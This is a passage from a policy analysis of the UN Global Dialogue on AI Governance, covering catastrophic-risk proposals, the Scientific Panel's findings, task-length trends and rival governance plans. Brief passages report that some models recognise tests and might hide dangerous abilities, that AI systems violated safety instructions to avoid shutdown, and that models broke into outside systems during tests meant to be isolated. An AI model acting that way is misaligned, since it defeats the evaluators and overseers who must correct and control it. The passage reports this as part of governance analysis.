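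Personal experience also has limits as evidence. Chair warned that a farming service with a male voice could make things worse in places with high levels of violence against women. Most engineers would not have thought of this. The warning may well be right, but one warning isn't enough to establish how often this happens or whether a female voice would help. A developer could offer different voices in different villages and have local researchers ask women privately how the service affected them.

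Some participants in the 8 July discussion of red lines wanted policymakers to act on harms that human rights groups have already documented, without waiting for scientific consensus. That seems right where a single case is enough to justify action. For example, a website doesn't need a study before it takes down a fake sexual image of a woman. But a health ministry deciding whether to fund 20 interpreters or 20 nurses needs to know how often the software makes mistakes.

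## Should a forum of all UN members deal with catastrophic AI risk?

Bąk and colleagues want the Dialogue to deal with catastrophic AI risks before a catastrophe occurs. A health ministry can count how often its software makes mistakes before deciding what to do about them, but governments can't wait to count catastrophes, because the first one might kill millions of people.

They propose a standing workstream with members from every region. It could commission independent technical assessments of what a model can do, so that it wouldn't have to rely on the company that built it. Governments and researchers from the Global Majority would help write the risk frameworks, which list dangers and set the thresholds at which somebody has to act. The proposal doesn't define catastrophic or existential risk, terms that usually cover harms ranging from mass death to human extinction or the permanent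 loss of humanity's prospects. It also doesn't explain what would happen if a model crossed a threshold.

The power to commission assessments would fill a gap. The Scientific Panel's members can report that nobody has tested for some danger, but their job does not include ordering the test. A workstream could begin with models that developers publish for download, which testers can examine without permission.

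Suppose its members wanted to know whether a beginner could use such a model to break into a water company's computers. They could ask universities in Nairobi and São Paulo to build copies of typical systems and recruit 40 volunteers. Half would get a week with the model, and the other half a week with an ordinary search engine. If 12 of the 20 with the model got in, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, water regulators everywhere would have a good reason to improve security.

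### How the essay joins inclusion to catastrophe

Bąk and colleagues want poorer countries to have more say over AI and the UN to spend more time on extinction. Others who want poorer countries to have more say often want the UN to spend less time on extinction. Bąk and colleagues write that policymakers in their region struggle just to keep pace with foreign technology and have hardly begun to discuss catastrophic risk. They don't want wealthy governments, AI companies and Northern research institutions to have that discussion alone. The two halves of their essay share the principle that people who bear a risk should help define it.

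This principle applies better to settling how much risk is acceptable than to estimating the risk, and a risk framework has to do both. Living in Dhaka doesn't help anyone estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist make a virus. But suppose testers estimate that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people, or an average of 1,000 deaths a year. No test can show whether the model's benefits justify that risk. If 900 of those expected deaths are in countries with few intensive care beds, and nearly all of the company's revenue comes from elsewhere, the company and its home government have a weak claim to decide alone.

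The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that leading developers define their own risk thresholds, without standardised tests or outside verification. It also found that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI, because many countries there have less capacity to limit the damage.

Local knowledge can also improve the technical estimates. The Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which a tester in London might not think to simulate.

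### What the Scientific Panel reported

The Panel's 40 members wrote their Preliminary Report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. UN staff helped with the drafting but answered to the Panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. Even broad agreement has some value because the members include experts from the United States, China and Russia.

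Their main finding on safety is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. Once several models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show which is more capable. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they might hide a dangerous ability until the test is over. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

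The evidence is most concrete for cybersecurity. On CyberGym, a test in which AI systems reproduce known flaws in real software, the top success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. In the spring of 2026, models found many previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders found these flaws first, but attackers could use the same ability. Developers gave only organisations they selected access to the strongest models, although people in every country use the affected software.

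The evidence for the worst scenarios is thinner. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the Panel concluded that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also wrote that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs for biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Bengio said before Geneva that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. The lack of a guarantee is a reason for caution, but a government can infer very little from it about how likely the harm is.

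For several of its points about severe risk, the Panel cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio also led. Delegates who have read the same warning from both should not treat it as two independent findings.

The Panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. Guterres therefore told governments at the launch, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). How far they follow that advice should depend on the measure. A shared system for reporting incidents costs little and is easy to change if the fears turn out to be wrong. A worldwide ban on training larger models would cost a great deal, so governments can reasonably ask for stronger evidence first.

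### How long a task can AI complete?

Another reason for urgency, according to Bąk and colleagues, is that AI systems can complete longer and more complex tasks than before. The best-known measurements come from METR, the research organisation that also tracks companies' safety frameworks. Its testers record how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

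In July the Panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and it expected them to complete tasks that take humans days or weeks soon if the trend continued. METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then, within five months of the Panel's forecast, the best models could complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

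At that rate, the time horizon would grow about tenfold a year, and almost sevenfold in the ten months between the Geneva session and the next one in New York. That is a serious problem for any mechanism that reports once a year.

The figures need some care:

- **Meaning.** A horizon of one week doesn't mean that a model works alone for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures the difficulty of a task. The human times are probably too long, because the testers knew less about each task than professionals know about their own work.
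- **Precision.** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 40-hour week, that is a range of about 17 to 92 hours.
- **Scale.** Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, as Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Equal multiples therefore don't represent equal amounts of progress.

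Models also do worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six leading models real office tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

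The evidence of rapid AI progress bears more directly on cyberattacks than on a permanent loss of control. Developers can train models most effectively on tasks with results that a computer can check, and hacking is one of these because an attacker either gets in or doesn't. Deceiving developers for months, however, would presumably take better judgement than today's models have.

Some of these concerns have become less theoretical since the Geneva meeting. Between July and October 2026, several leading companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems, in some cases during tests that should have had no connection to outside networks. In September the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

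### The case for a universal forum, and its limits

A virus or cyberattack created with AI can spread to countries that had no say over that AI. According to the Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Tammsaar, one of the Geneva Co-Chairs, told UN News that the concentration of leading developers in two countries leaves the rest with a lot of questions. Those countries can raise their questions in a forum of all UN members.

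It doesn't give them any way to make a company answer. Those two countries have the models, most of the people who understand them, and the governments that could order a company to stop. If a workstream concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the company could still release it the next day. This is a good objection to any proposal that relies on the Dialogue to enforce rules.

The argument about power over AI developers is weaker against the essay's proposal, because setting thresholds and commissioning tests don't require that power. As for technical knowledge, the Panel found that most governments in advanced economies also lack the staff to keep up, so a meeting of twenty rich countries would have some of the same trouble.

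The objection that such a forum would be too slow is harder to answer. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* using General Assembly resolutions so that most countries can proceed when a great power objects. That would get round a veto in the negotiations, but it wouldn't change what AI laboratories in California or Beijing do.

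Secrecy is a problem too. If testers discover that a model can help someone make a pathogen, they should not circulate the details to 193 delegations. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, surveyed and interviewed experts about where countries could cooperate soon. The most feasible areas were capacity-building, incident reporting and shared lists of risks, because countries can cooperate on these without revealing sensitive details. The experts also rated companies lowest of all actors on qualities such as transparency and accountability, which supports the essay's demand for independent assessments.

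The same experts ranked military uses of AI as the most severe risk. Resolution 79/325 excludes these uses from the Dialogue, so even a well-funded workstream could not address them. The Panel also left out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

### Would it push other harms aside?

The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG Delhi), an Indian research centre, made a joint submission with the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups and academics. They asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and to prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They also wanted it to consider people whom AI safety debates tend to overlook, such as the low-paid workers, many of them women, who label training data.

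A reasonable objection to covering catastrophic risk is that the Dialogue has little time or money. Delegates who spend an afternoon on engineered viruses can't spend it on welfare software that is already stopping people's payments. Large risks also tend to attract senior officials, who may then regard the other subjects as secondary.

But the two positions overlap. CCG Delhi and its partner asked for a wider definition of safety without asking the UN to ignore frontier risks. Their priorities include cybersecurity, where the Panel has its best evidence of a severe risk. Like Bąk and colleagues, they want a clear taxonomy of risks and want people in the Global Majority to help decide what counts as a risk.

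They overlap in practice as well. CCG Delhi and its partner proposed shared systems for reporting incidents, assessing risks and auditing products. An incident form needs to record which system failed, what happened, whom it harmed and how the operator found out. A legal aid group could use that form to report a wrongly stopped payment, and a hospital could use it to report an AI agent that got into its patient records. A workstream that built the form first would help both, even if the worst fears about AI prove wrong.

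The disagreement would return over expensive work. Testing a model for help with biological weapons requires specialists and secure facilities, and the same money might pay for audits of welfare software in several countries. National governments already fund some tests for severe risks, but few have reason to pay for another country's welfare audits. UN money would therefore probably do more good if spent on those audits, and the workstream could ask national testers to run the biological weapons tests.

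### Other places to do the work

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and experts called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Semafor doubted that the United States or China would slow down to adopt such limits. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of an agreement.

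A red line is useful only if others can tell when someone has crossed it. CFG suggests building tamper-evident recorders into AI chips so that neutral inspectors could check how a company had used the chips to train a model. This might work because very few companies make the most advanced chips, but the United States would have to cooperate, since Nvidia designs most of those chips there.

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for a new International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Dialogue. The agency would support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments train regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states and add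 others later, rather than wait for all countries to agree. The agency would eventually need the United States and China but could start without them.

That would be faster than the Dialogue but less inclusive. Chesterman and Hall name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as possible founders. Their list, which is not exhaustive, includes no country from Africa or Latin America. Those regions could end up inheriting others' frameworks, which Bąk and colleagues want to prevent.

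Some governments already have institutes that test advanced AI, and these cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CFG points out that the institutes have testing capacity the UN lacks. The British institute examines leading models before release, under agreements with developers. CFG would link the institutes' methods to UN reporting, and Chesterman and Hall would house the network permanently in the agency they propose.

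| Venue | Who takes part | What it could do about severe risks | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workstream of the Dialogue | All UN members | Agree on definitions, collect incident reports, request tests | No testers of its own, and no military AI |
| Network of national institutes | Countries with an institute | Test models, sometimes before release | Few members, and testers need companies' consent |
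| International AI agency | Willing states at first | Support testing standards and share warnings | Does not exist, and might start without the two leading AI powers |
| Red-lines agreement | States that sign | Prohibit the most dangerous uses or abilities | No text, and compliance is hard to check |

The Panel described the existing venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and called a UN platform "one promising option" that would complement them. Dividing the work between venues seems better than choosing one. The institutes have the testers and can keep a dangerous finding secret. Because the Dialogue includes all UN members, it is the better place to decide what counts as a serious incident, who must be told about it, and how much risk countries without AI companies are willing to accept.

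Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Lagos hospital's computers. The hospital files the agreed form with a Nigerian agency, which passes the technical details to the institutes and a short public summary to the workstream. An institute reproduces the attack, tells the developer and sends repair instructions to every government on the contact list. At the next Dialogue, the steward reports how long each step took. If governments in Europe received the instructions within two days and governments in West Africa waited three weeks, the delegates would have a specific failure to fix.

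## How was the essay received, and what did others propose instead?

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a reply to the essay or cited it. Tech Policy Press listed it as related reading below an article published the day after the essay, but that article doesn't mention the essay.

In its written consultation that spring, the UN asked what outcomes would make the first Dialogue a success and allowed 300 words for the answer. CFG asked for a shared problem statement, a working methodology and "a follow-up architecture", which is close to the essay's request. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, hoped instead for something like UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, with a clear statement that AI is usually a product and that normal liability rules apply to it. Bryson also wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat",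 and so would presumably reject the one workstream that Bąk and colleagues describe in detail.

The World Economic Forum's *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* has a title with nearly the same message as the June essay. It recommends networks in which governments share failed experiments without waiting for a yearly meeting, and trusted channels for quick contact after a safety incident. Those channels resemble the direct contact between regulators that AI Safety Asia wanted in March but its staff left out of the June essay.

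### Others who wanted more than principles

The most detailed plan came out five months before the essay. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed that governments negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap "rather than adding another declaration of principles". Both work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, and Norway funded the paper. The roadmap would have a short opening text and six annexes:

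- a shared framework for testing frontier models
- a declaration on AI and information integrity, covering elections and synthetic media
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
- minimum standards for AI in public administration
- a mechanism for making national rules compatible
- a paper on how existing institutions could divide the work

The process would take 24 months. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the outline and a year discussing the individual subjects, with technical briefs from the Scientific Panel. In the last six months, they would negotiate a draft and send it to the General Assembly.

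Civil society groups sent more written submissions than any other kind of participant, according to Aneja and Gupta. Two coalitions answered the question about success in particular detail. The Global South Alliance made red lines its priority, and the Global Digital Justice Forum told the UN on 7 May that it wanted consensus on twelve points. The table compares their answers with the essay and the roadmap.

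| | Essay | Roadmap | Global South Alliance | Global Digital Justice Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main result | A few workstreams | A negotiated text with six annexes | Agreed red lines, and a way to apply moratoria | Consensus on twelve points, including binding accountability standards |
| Who keeps it going | Named stewards | A small secretariat and a stakeholder reference group | A steering committee and working groups | An advisory group, with human rights bodies monitoring AI in use |
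| How outsiders get a hearing | A formal route for evidence | Written submissions that feed into each annex | Outside review of the summary before publication, and reports on how drafters used each contribution | At least half the speaking time, and a record of disagreements |
| Money | Not specified | A voluntary trust fund | The proposed Global Fund for AI, with tracking of the money | Public funding for a network of AI research centres |
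| Severe future risks | A standing workstream | Shared tests for frontier models | Less attention than present harms | A precautionary approach |

Camelli and de Mooij are more specific than the essay about almost everything, including what text governments would adopt and when. Their standards for public administration would also have helped in the invented case of Belmara. The standards cover procurement, audits and human oversight, and they apply to private contractors, whom the Universal Periodic Review can't cover.

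But the roadmap's six annexes cover most of civilian AI policy, so it narrows the agenda no better than the essay does. One annex is itself a declaration, which Camelli and de Mooij want to set "enforceable expectations" for online platforms, even though they call the annexes "frameworks rather than binding obligations". They expect each country to enforce these expectations through its justice system, regulators and human rights institutions, which would work poorly where regulators lack trained staff. Governments had also removed a planned resolution on AI governance from their own draft in 2025, which suggests limited appetite for a long negotiated text. In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* noted that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them.

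One workstream can fail without stopping the others, whereas a dispute over one annex could hold up the whole roadmap. But a steward's report has no official standing unless governments agree to use it. The two plans would work well together if stewards wrote the first drafts and governments negotiated only the ones that proved useful.

The Global South Alliance makes more specific proposals about evidence than the essay does. Bąk and colleagues ask for a formal route into the deliberations, while the Alliance asks for a report afterwards that explains what happened to each contribution. It also wants a civil society liaison to support the Co-Chairs before, during and after each session. These measures would require few resources, and they could have helped the Alliance find out why its red lines were missing from the areas of convergence.

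The Global Digital Justice Forum's proposals differ from the essay's more than they first appear to. In most of its twelve points, the Forum asks the Dialogue to recognise, affirm, underscore or endorse something, such as the climate-law principle that all countries have duties but rich ones have heavier duties. By the essay's definition, such a text would be a declaration, although an unusually demanding one. The first Dialogue had no power to adopt a declaration.

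Granting its request for half the speaking time in a two-day meeting would leave 193 governments about six hours to share, or less than two minutes each. This is a good reason to do most of the work between meetings, as both the essay and the Alliance suggest.

Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wanted the Geneva dialogue to produce a roadmap too, but one built on shared science. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, and co-led the safety session in Geneva. The roadmap would connect the reports on AI safety, link the national testing institutes to the Scientific Panel, and fund open research. Finlay compares this to aviation, where governments set up a permanent UN agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. The comparison supports the essay's argument, because Finlay would have counted "a shared commitment"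 as success in Geneva, rather than a new agency.

### A network without a centre

Some researchers opposed centralizing AI governance. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues called attempts to consolidate it "premature". They work with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, two think tanks that receive donations from large technology companies.

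They argue that AI changes too fast for any single body to keep up. A "network of networks" can try several approaches at once, and if one group stalls, the others can continue. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. Engineers, companies and non-profit groups agree on its technical rules, with limited government involvement. They concede that this loose arrangement also helped harmful information spread and left security and privacy problems that engineers had to fix later.

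There is some evidence for their view. The best example of follow-through from any recent statement is the OECD's reporting system for the Hiroshima code of conduct, which a small group of rich countries started. The same route had worked before, when Japan suggested in 2016 that the G7 study AI. The G7 passed the job to the OECD, whose 2019 principles became the basis for a G20 text.

Bąk and colleagues could reply that a workstream with a steward would just be another part of the network, not the kind of central regulator that Kerry and colleagues oppose, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues also see a "vital organizing function" for the UN in capacity-building, and they want more people from poorer countries in the bodies that write technical standards.

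The main disagreement is about who gets into the network. Kerry and colleagues show that the hubs of AI governance tend to be where the research, investment and internet infrastructure already are. They cite an estimate that total AI investment is $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. If governance follows the same pattern, most African countries will join late or not at all, and the people already in the network have little reason to change that. A forum that includes every country from the start doesn't have this problem, though it has others.

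Overlapping groups also burden small countries more than large ones. The Scientific Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). A large foreign ministry can assign someone to each important forum, but a ministry with two AI specialists has to skip most of them. Before the Geneva meeting, Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that it remained to be seen whether these efforts were adding up to anything coherent.

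By the summer of 2026 the two sides had moved closer. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among AI governance specialists that Kerry helped to organise in July. One speaker said that the UN's most plausible role was as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating institutions that already exist. To do this, the UN would still need a list of subjects, a contact person for each and a date to report back, which is most of what the essay asks for in its first point.

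### Is it enough to keep rivals talking?

In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, Komaitis (2026) set a much lower standard for the Dialogue than the essay did. Komaitis, who has worked on internet policy for many years, wrote that success would mean governments "remain willing to engage one another" on AI. Komaitis compared this to the November 1985 meeting in Geneva between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, which produced no grand agreement but showed that rivals could talk before they trusted each other.

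The three temptations are to avoid discussing security, to let security take over the conversation, and to treat developing countries as territory for the United States and China to win. Governments had already partly given in to the first by excluding military AI from the Dialogue.

One argument for a low standard is that heavy demands at the first session might have given the United States, which had objected to the forum in February, a reason to stay away. Without the United States, the other countries would have little influence on the companies that build the leading models, even if they appointed stewards.

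But the history of 1985 also supports the essay. American and Soviet arms negotiators had been meeting in Geneva since March of that year, and they kept working after the two leaders flew home. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. The leaders' willingness to talk had an effect partly because officials had a job that continued between summits. The Dialogue has almost nobody with such a job, since the Co-Chairs change every year.

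In a second article after Geneva, *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) raises a harder problem: governments have no shared aim for AI. The people who built the internet all wanted to let any network connect to any other. Governments disagree about whether AI is mainly for economic growth, scientific discovery or strategic advantage, and Komaitis argues that no amount of procedure will settle that.

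This is true of the Dialogue as a whole but much less so of a single workstream. Governments that disagree about the purpose of AI could still agree on what goes on an incident form, just as countries with very different economies use the same shipping containers. The lack of a common aim is a bigger problem when somebody has to choose between workstreams, and the essay offers no guidance on how to choose.

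Komaitis also criticised the UN for treating companies, developers and civil society groups as guests, arguing that "consultation is episodic, while collaboration is institutional." The essay makes a very similar argument, though Komaitis expected much less from the first session.

### Treaties and technical standards

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, does what the essay doesn't and says what to leave out. The paper comes from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, and Stauffacher wrote it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It divides AI governance into three layers:

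1. **A narrow treaty.** Binding rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm.
2. **Voluntary technical cooperation.** Countries would share testing methods, incident-report formats and standards for documenting models.
3. **National choice.** Each country would keep full control of everything else, including rules on content, data and industrial policy.

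The treaty would cover only systems that can do much more than earlier ones and whose training took more arithmetic operations than a set threshold. Stauffacher would put that threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, which is ten to a hundred times the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk, and very few models would exceed it. The Scientific Panel would review the threshold regularly because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing.

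Stauffacher takes the idea from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure could bring down the global system and left other banking rules to each country. Poorer countries that signed the AI treaty would get benefits in return, such as help adapting open models and shared regional computing centres. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange, although Stauffacher notes that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers never fully kept their promises.

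Stauffacher's proposal is a clearer offer to governments than anything in the essay, because a finance minister in a poor country can see what the country would give up and what it would receive. The two might conflict over who sets the threshold, since the essay calls for governments and researchers from the Global Majority to help write the risk frameworks, while Stauffacher leaves the review to the Panel's 40 scientists. The Panel also lacks the authority to set a threshold, because the General Assembly told it not to recommend policies. The rules on military misuse would need another forum or a new mandate.

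The banking comparison is also weaker than it looks. The Basel Committee, which wrote many of those rules, had members from fewer than thirty jurisdictions, and its standards have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. Its record shows that a small group of experts can write voluntary standards, but is little evidence that 193 governments could agree on a treaty.

Singapore also wants a treaty, in the form of a UN framework convention on AI safety. Such conventions usually set out general duties and let members add detailed agreements later. In September, Singapore's foreign minister told the General Assembly that it was too late to ask for a pause in AI development but that institutions to set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). CNA reported that the plan might include a new international institution.

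It is probably the most ambitious proposal for AI governance architecture from the authors' own region. A convention can create a secretariat, a budget and a duty to report, which the Dialogue cannot do for itself. The main drawback is time. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and the first agreement under it with binding targets took effect in 2005. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in July that binding global rules on AI are essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Workstreams could start now and produce definitions that a convention would need later, so Bąk and colleagues have no reason to oppose Singapore's plan.

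Several officials whom Stokel-Walker heard in Geneva had more confidence in technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it called the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. Standards don't require a treaty, and companies often follow them because their customers ask for it.

China has prepared for this work better than most countries. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn the ITU standard into a shared testing system. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, said of the Chinese that "they have planned it, they have organized themselves", while many Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. According to Kerry and colleagues, the main international committee on AI standards had members from 59 countries in early 2025, which left about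 130 UN members without a seat. Relying on standards makes the essay's call for trained people from more countries more urgent, because a developer who meets a badly chosen benchmark can still truthfully call a product compliant.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

Surprisingly, the essay names neither the United States nor China. On 24 September 2025, the day before the President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No American official took part in the launch, although Microsoft and Meta did, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

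The Trump administration objects to international bodies mainly because it thinks they promote burdensome rules and cultural agendas that conflict with American values, and because it worries about China's growing influence over them. Kratsios also dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation". The administration would rather spread American technology, so that other countries build their own services on it and adopt American standards.

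The United States took part in Geneva, but at working level. According to Tanner and colleagues, its speaker, Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Attending was a small step up from missing the launch, but there was no sign that Washington had changed its view of what the forum should do.

The State Department's *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* argues that countries that try to build everything at home will waste their money. It offers the American approach to 5G mobile networks as an alternative. The United States had no large manufacturer of the core equipment, so American companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on cloud services, software and AI.

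The same thinking led to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in late June 2026. Ten joined at the summit, including Costa Rica, which had co-led the talks on the Dialogue's rules, and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the session in Geneva less than two weeks later. Both governments evidently saw no need to choose between Pax Silica and the Dialogue.

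Buying good technology from a friendly country is often sensible, and nothing in the essay contradicts this. But a small welfare ministry needs its own evaluators even if it buys everything from allies. American buyers of 5G equipment had engineers who could inspect it and more than one supplier to choose from, while such a ministry usually has neither.

Countries can also lose access to AI models from friendly suppliers. Komaitis noted that shortly before the Geneva session, an American export control order forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline worldwide. Many Pax Silica signatories then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A UN workstream couldn't have restored that access, but it could have helped governments compare alternatives.

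China supports a central role for the UN and says AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS interprets this as a way to weaken American leadership and gain goodwill, and China's motives are surely mixed. China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026.

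China can immediately offer developing countries strong AI models, which its companies release for anyone to download and adapt. Participants in the July discussion thought these releases had done more for other countries' capacity than China's diplomatic promises had. They were less impressed by the new organisation, which had few African members and no Western ones. One line of the summary described it as "more of an optics exercise".

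On paper, the Chinese organisation is closer to being an institution than the Dialogue is, since it will have a founding agreement and probably a headquarters. But the essay also asks who builds an institution and for whom, and one powerful government designed this one before its members joined. Kerry and colleagues point out that China also prefers a UN in which only states decide. So although China supports the Dialogue, it probably doesn't support a formal way for civil society to submit evidence to it.

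### Choosing among other people's designs

In *The politics of inevitability*, Schoemaker (2026) considers these offers from the position of a country that will never have a leading AI company. Schoemaker, who heads a research group on digital governance at the Geneva Graduate Institute, counts four governance models on offer in July 2026: the UN Dialogue, China's organisation, Pax Silica and a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded American body to check frontier AI models before they reach the US market, much as a private regulator already oversees American stockbrokers.

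All four ask smaller countries to support a design made elsewhere. Schoemaker thinks governments accept this too easily because they have also accepted a forecast that the leading companies will stay far ahead forever, which would leave a poor country little choice but to pick a patron. If open models remain good enough to build on, it has time to develop other options. Nobody knows yet which forecast is right.

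Schoemaker would prefer countries to pool their resources. They could buy AI systems jointly, share computing centres, and negotiate as one market. In November 2025 the Smart Africa alliance set up an Africa AI Council to do some of this. The UN would lend these countries its legitimacy and help them agree on a strategy.

Schoemaker offers a friendly challenge to the essay. The essay starts with a UN forum and asks countries to take up posts in it, whereas Schoemaker starts with what might give those countries bargaining power. Schoemaker agrees that the UN is the only forum where a state doesn't have to pick a side first. Bąk and colleagues could answer that regionally balanced stewards would let less powerful countries write the design themselves, but a steward from a small country with nothing to trade could still only make requests.

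The case for pooling is unproven too. Schoemaker admits that African leaders have announced far more money for AI than anyone has paid out, and asks under what conditions pooling produces real leverage "rather than shared dependence". A joint purchase could test this. Suppose eight Southeast Asian welfare ministries would each pay $2 million a year for the same fraud detector, but the supplier has refused to give any of them the right to test it. If they offered a single contract worth $16 million a year that included that right, the supplier would have to accept the term or risk losing all eight customers.

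## What did Geneva produce, measured against the essay's tests?

The governments that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July could discuss these designs but had no power to adopt them. Before the session, López told reporters that the process aimed to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

The UN counted delegations from 163 countries. CADE reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. EJIL: Talk! gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries. Some of these figures may include people who registered but did not attend, or who were in Geneva for the other digital meetings that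 week.

Even the lowest count is an achievement. Before the launch, UN officials had found that 118 countries had no part in any prominent AI governance initiative. If all 163 delegations came from UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of those 118 countries attended in Geneva.

The format left little room for debate. In the thematic sessions, people who had signed up in advance spoke after a panel discussion, and the United Nations hoped this would produce "possible priority actions" for the Co-Chairs to consider. The last afternoon's programme had 90 minutes of government statements, a 90-minute plenary called "Dialogue of Dialogues" and a half-hour closing ceremony.

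### What the Co-Chairs reported

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page Co-Chairs' Summary on 8 September, two months after the session. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces. In short:

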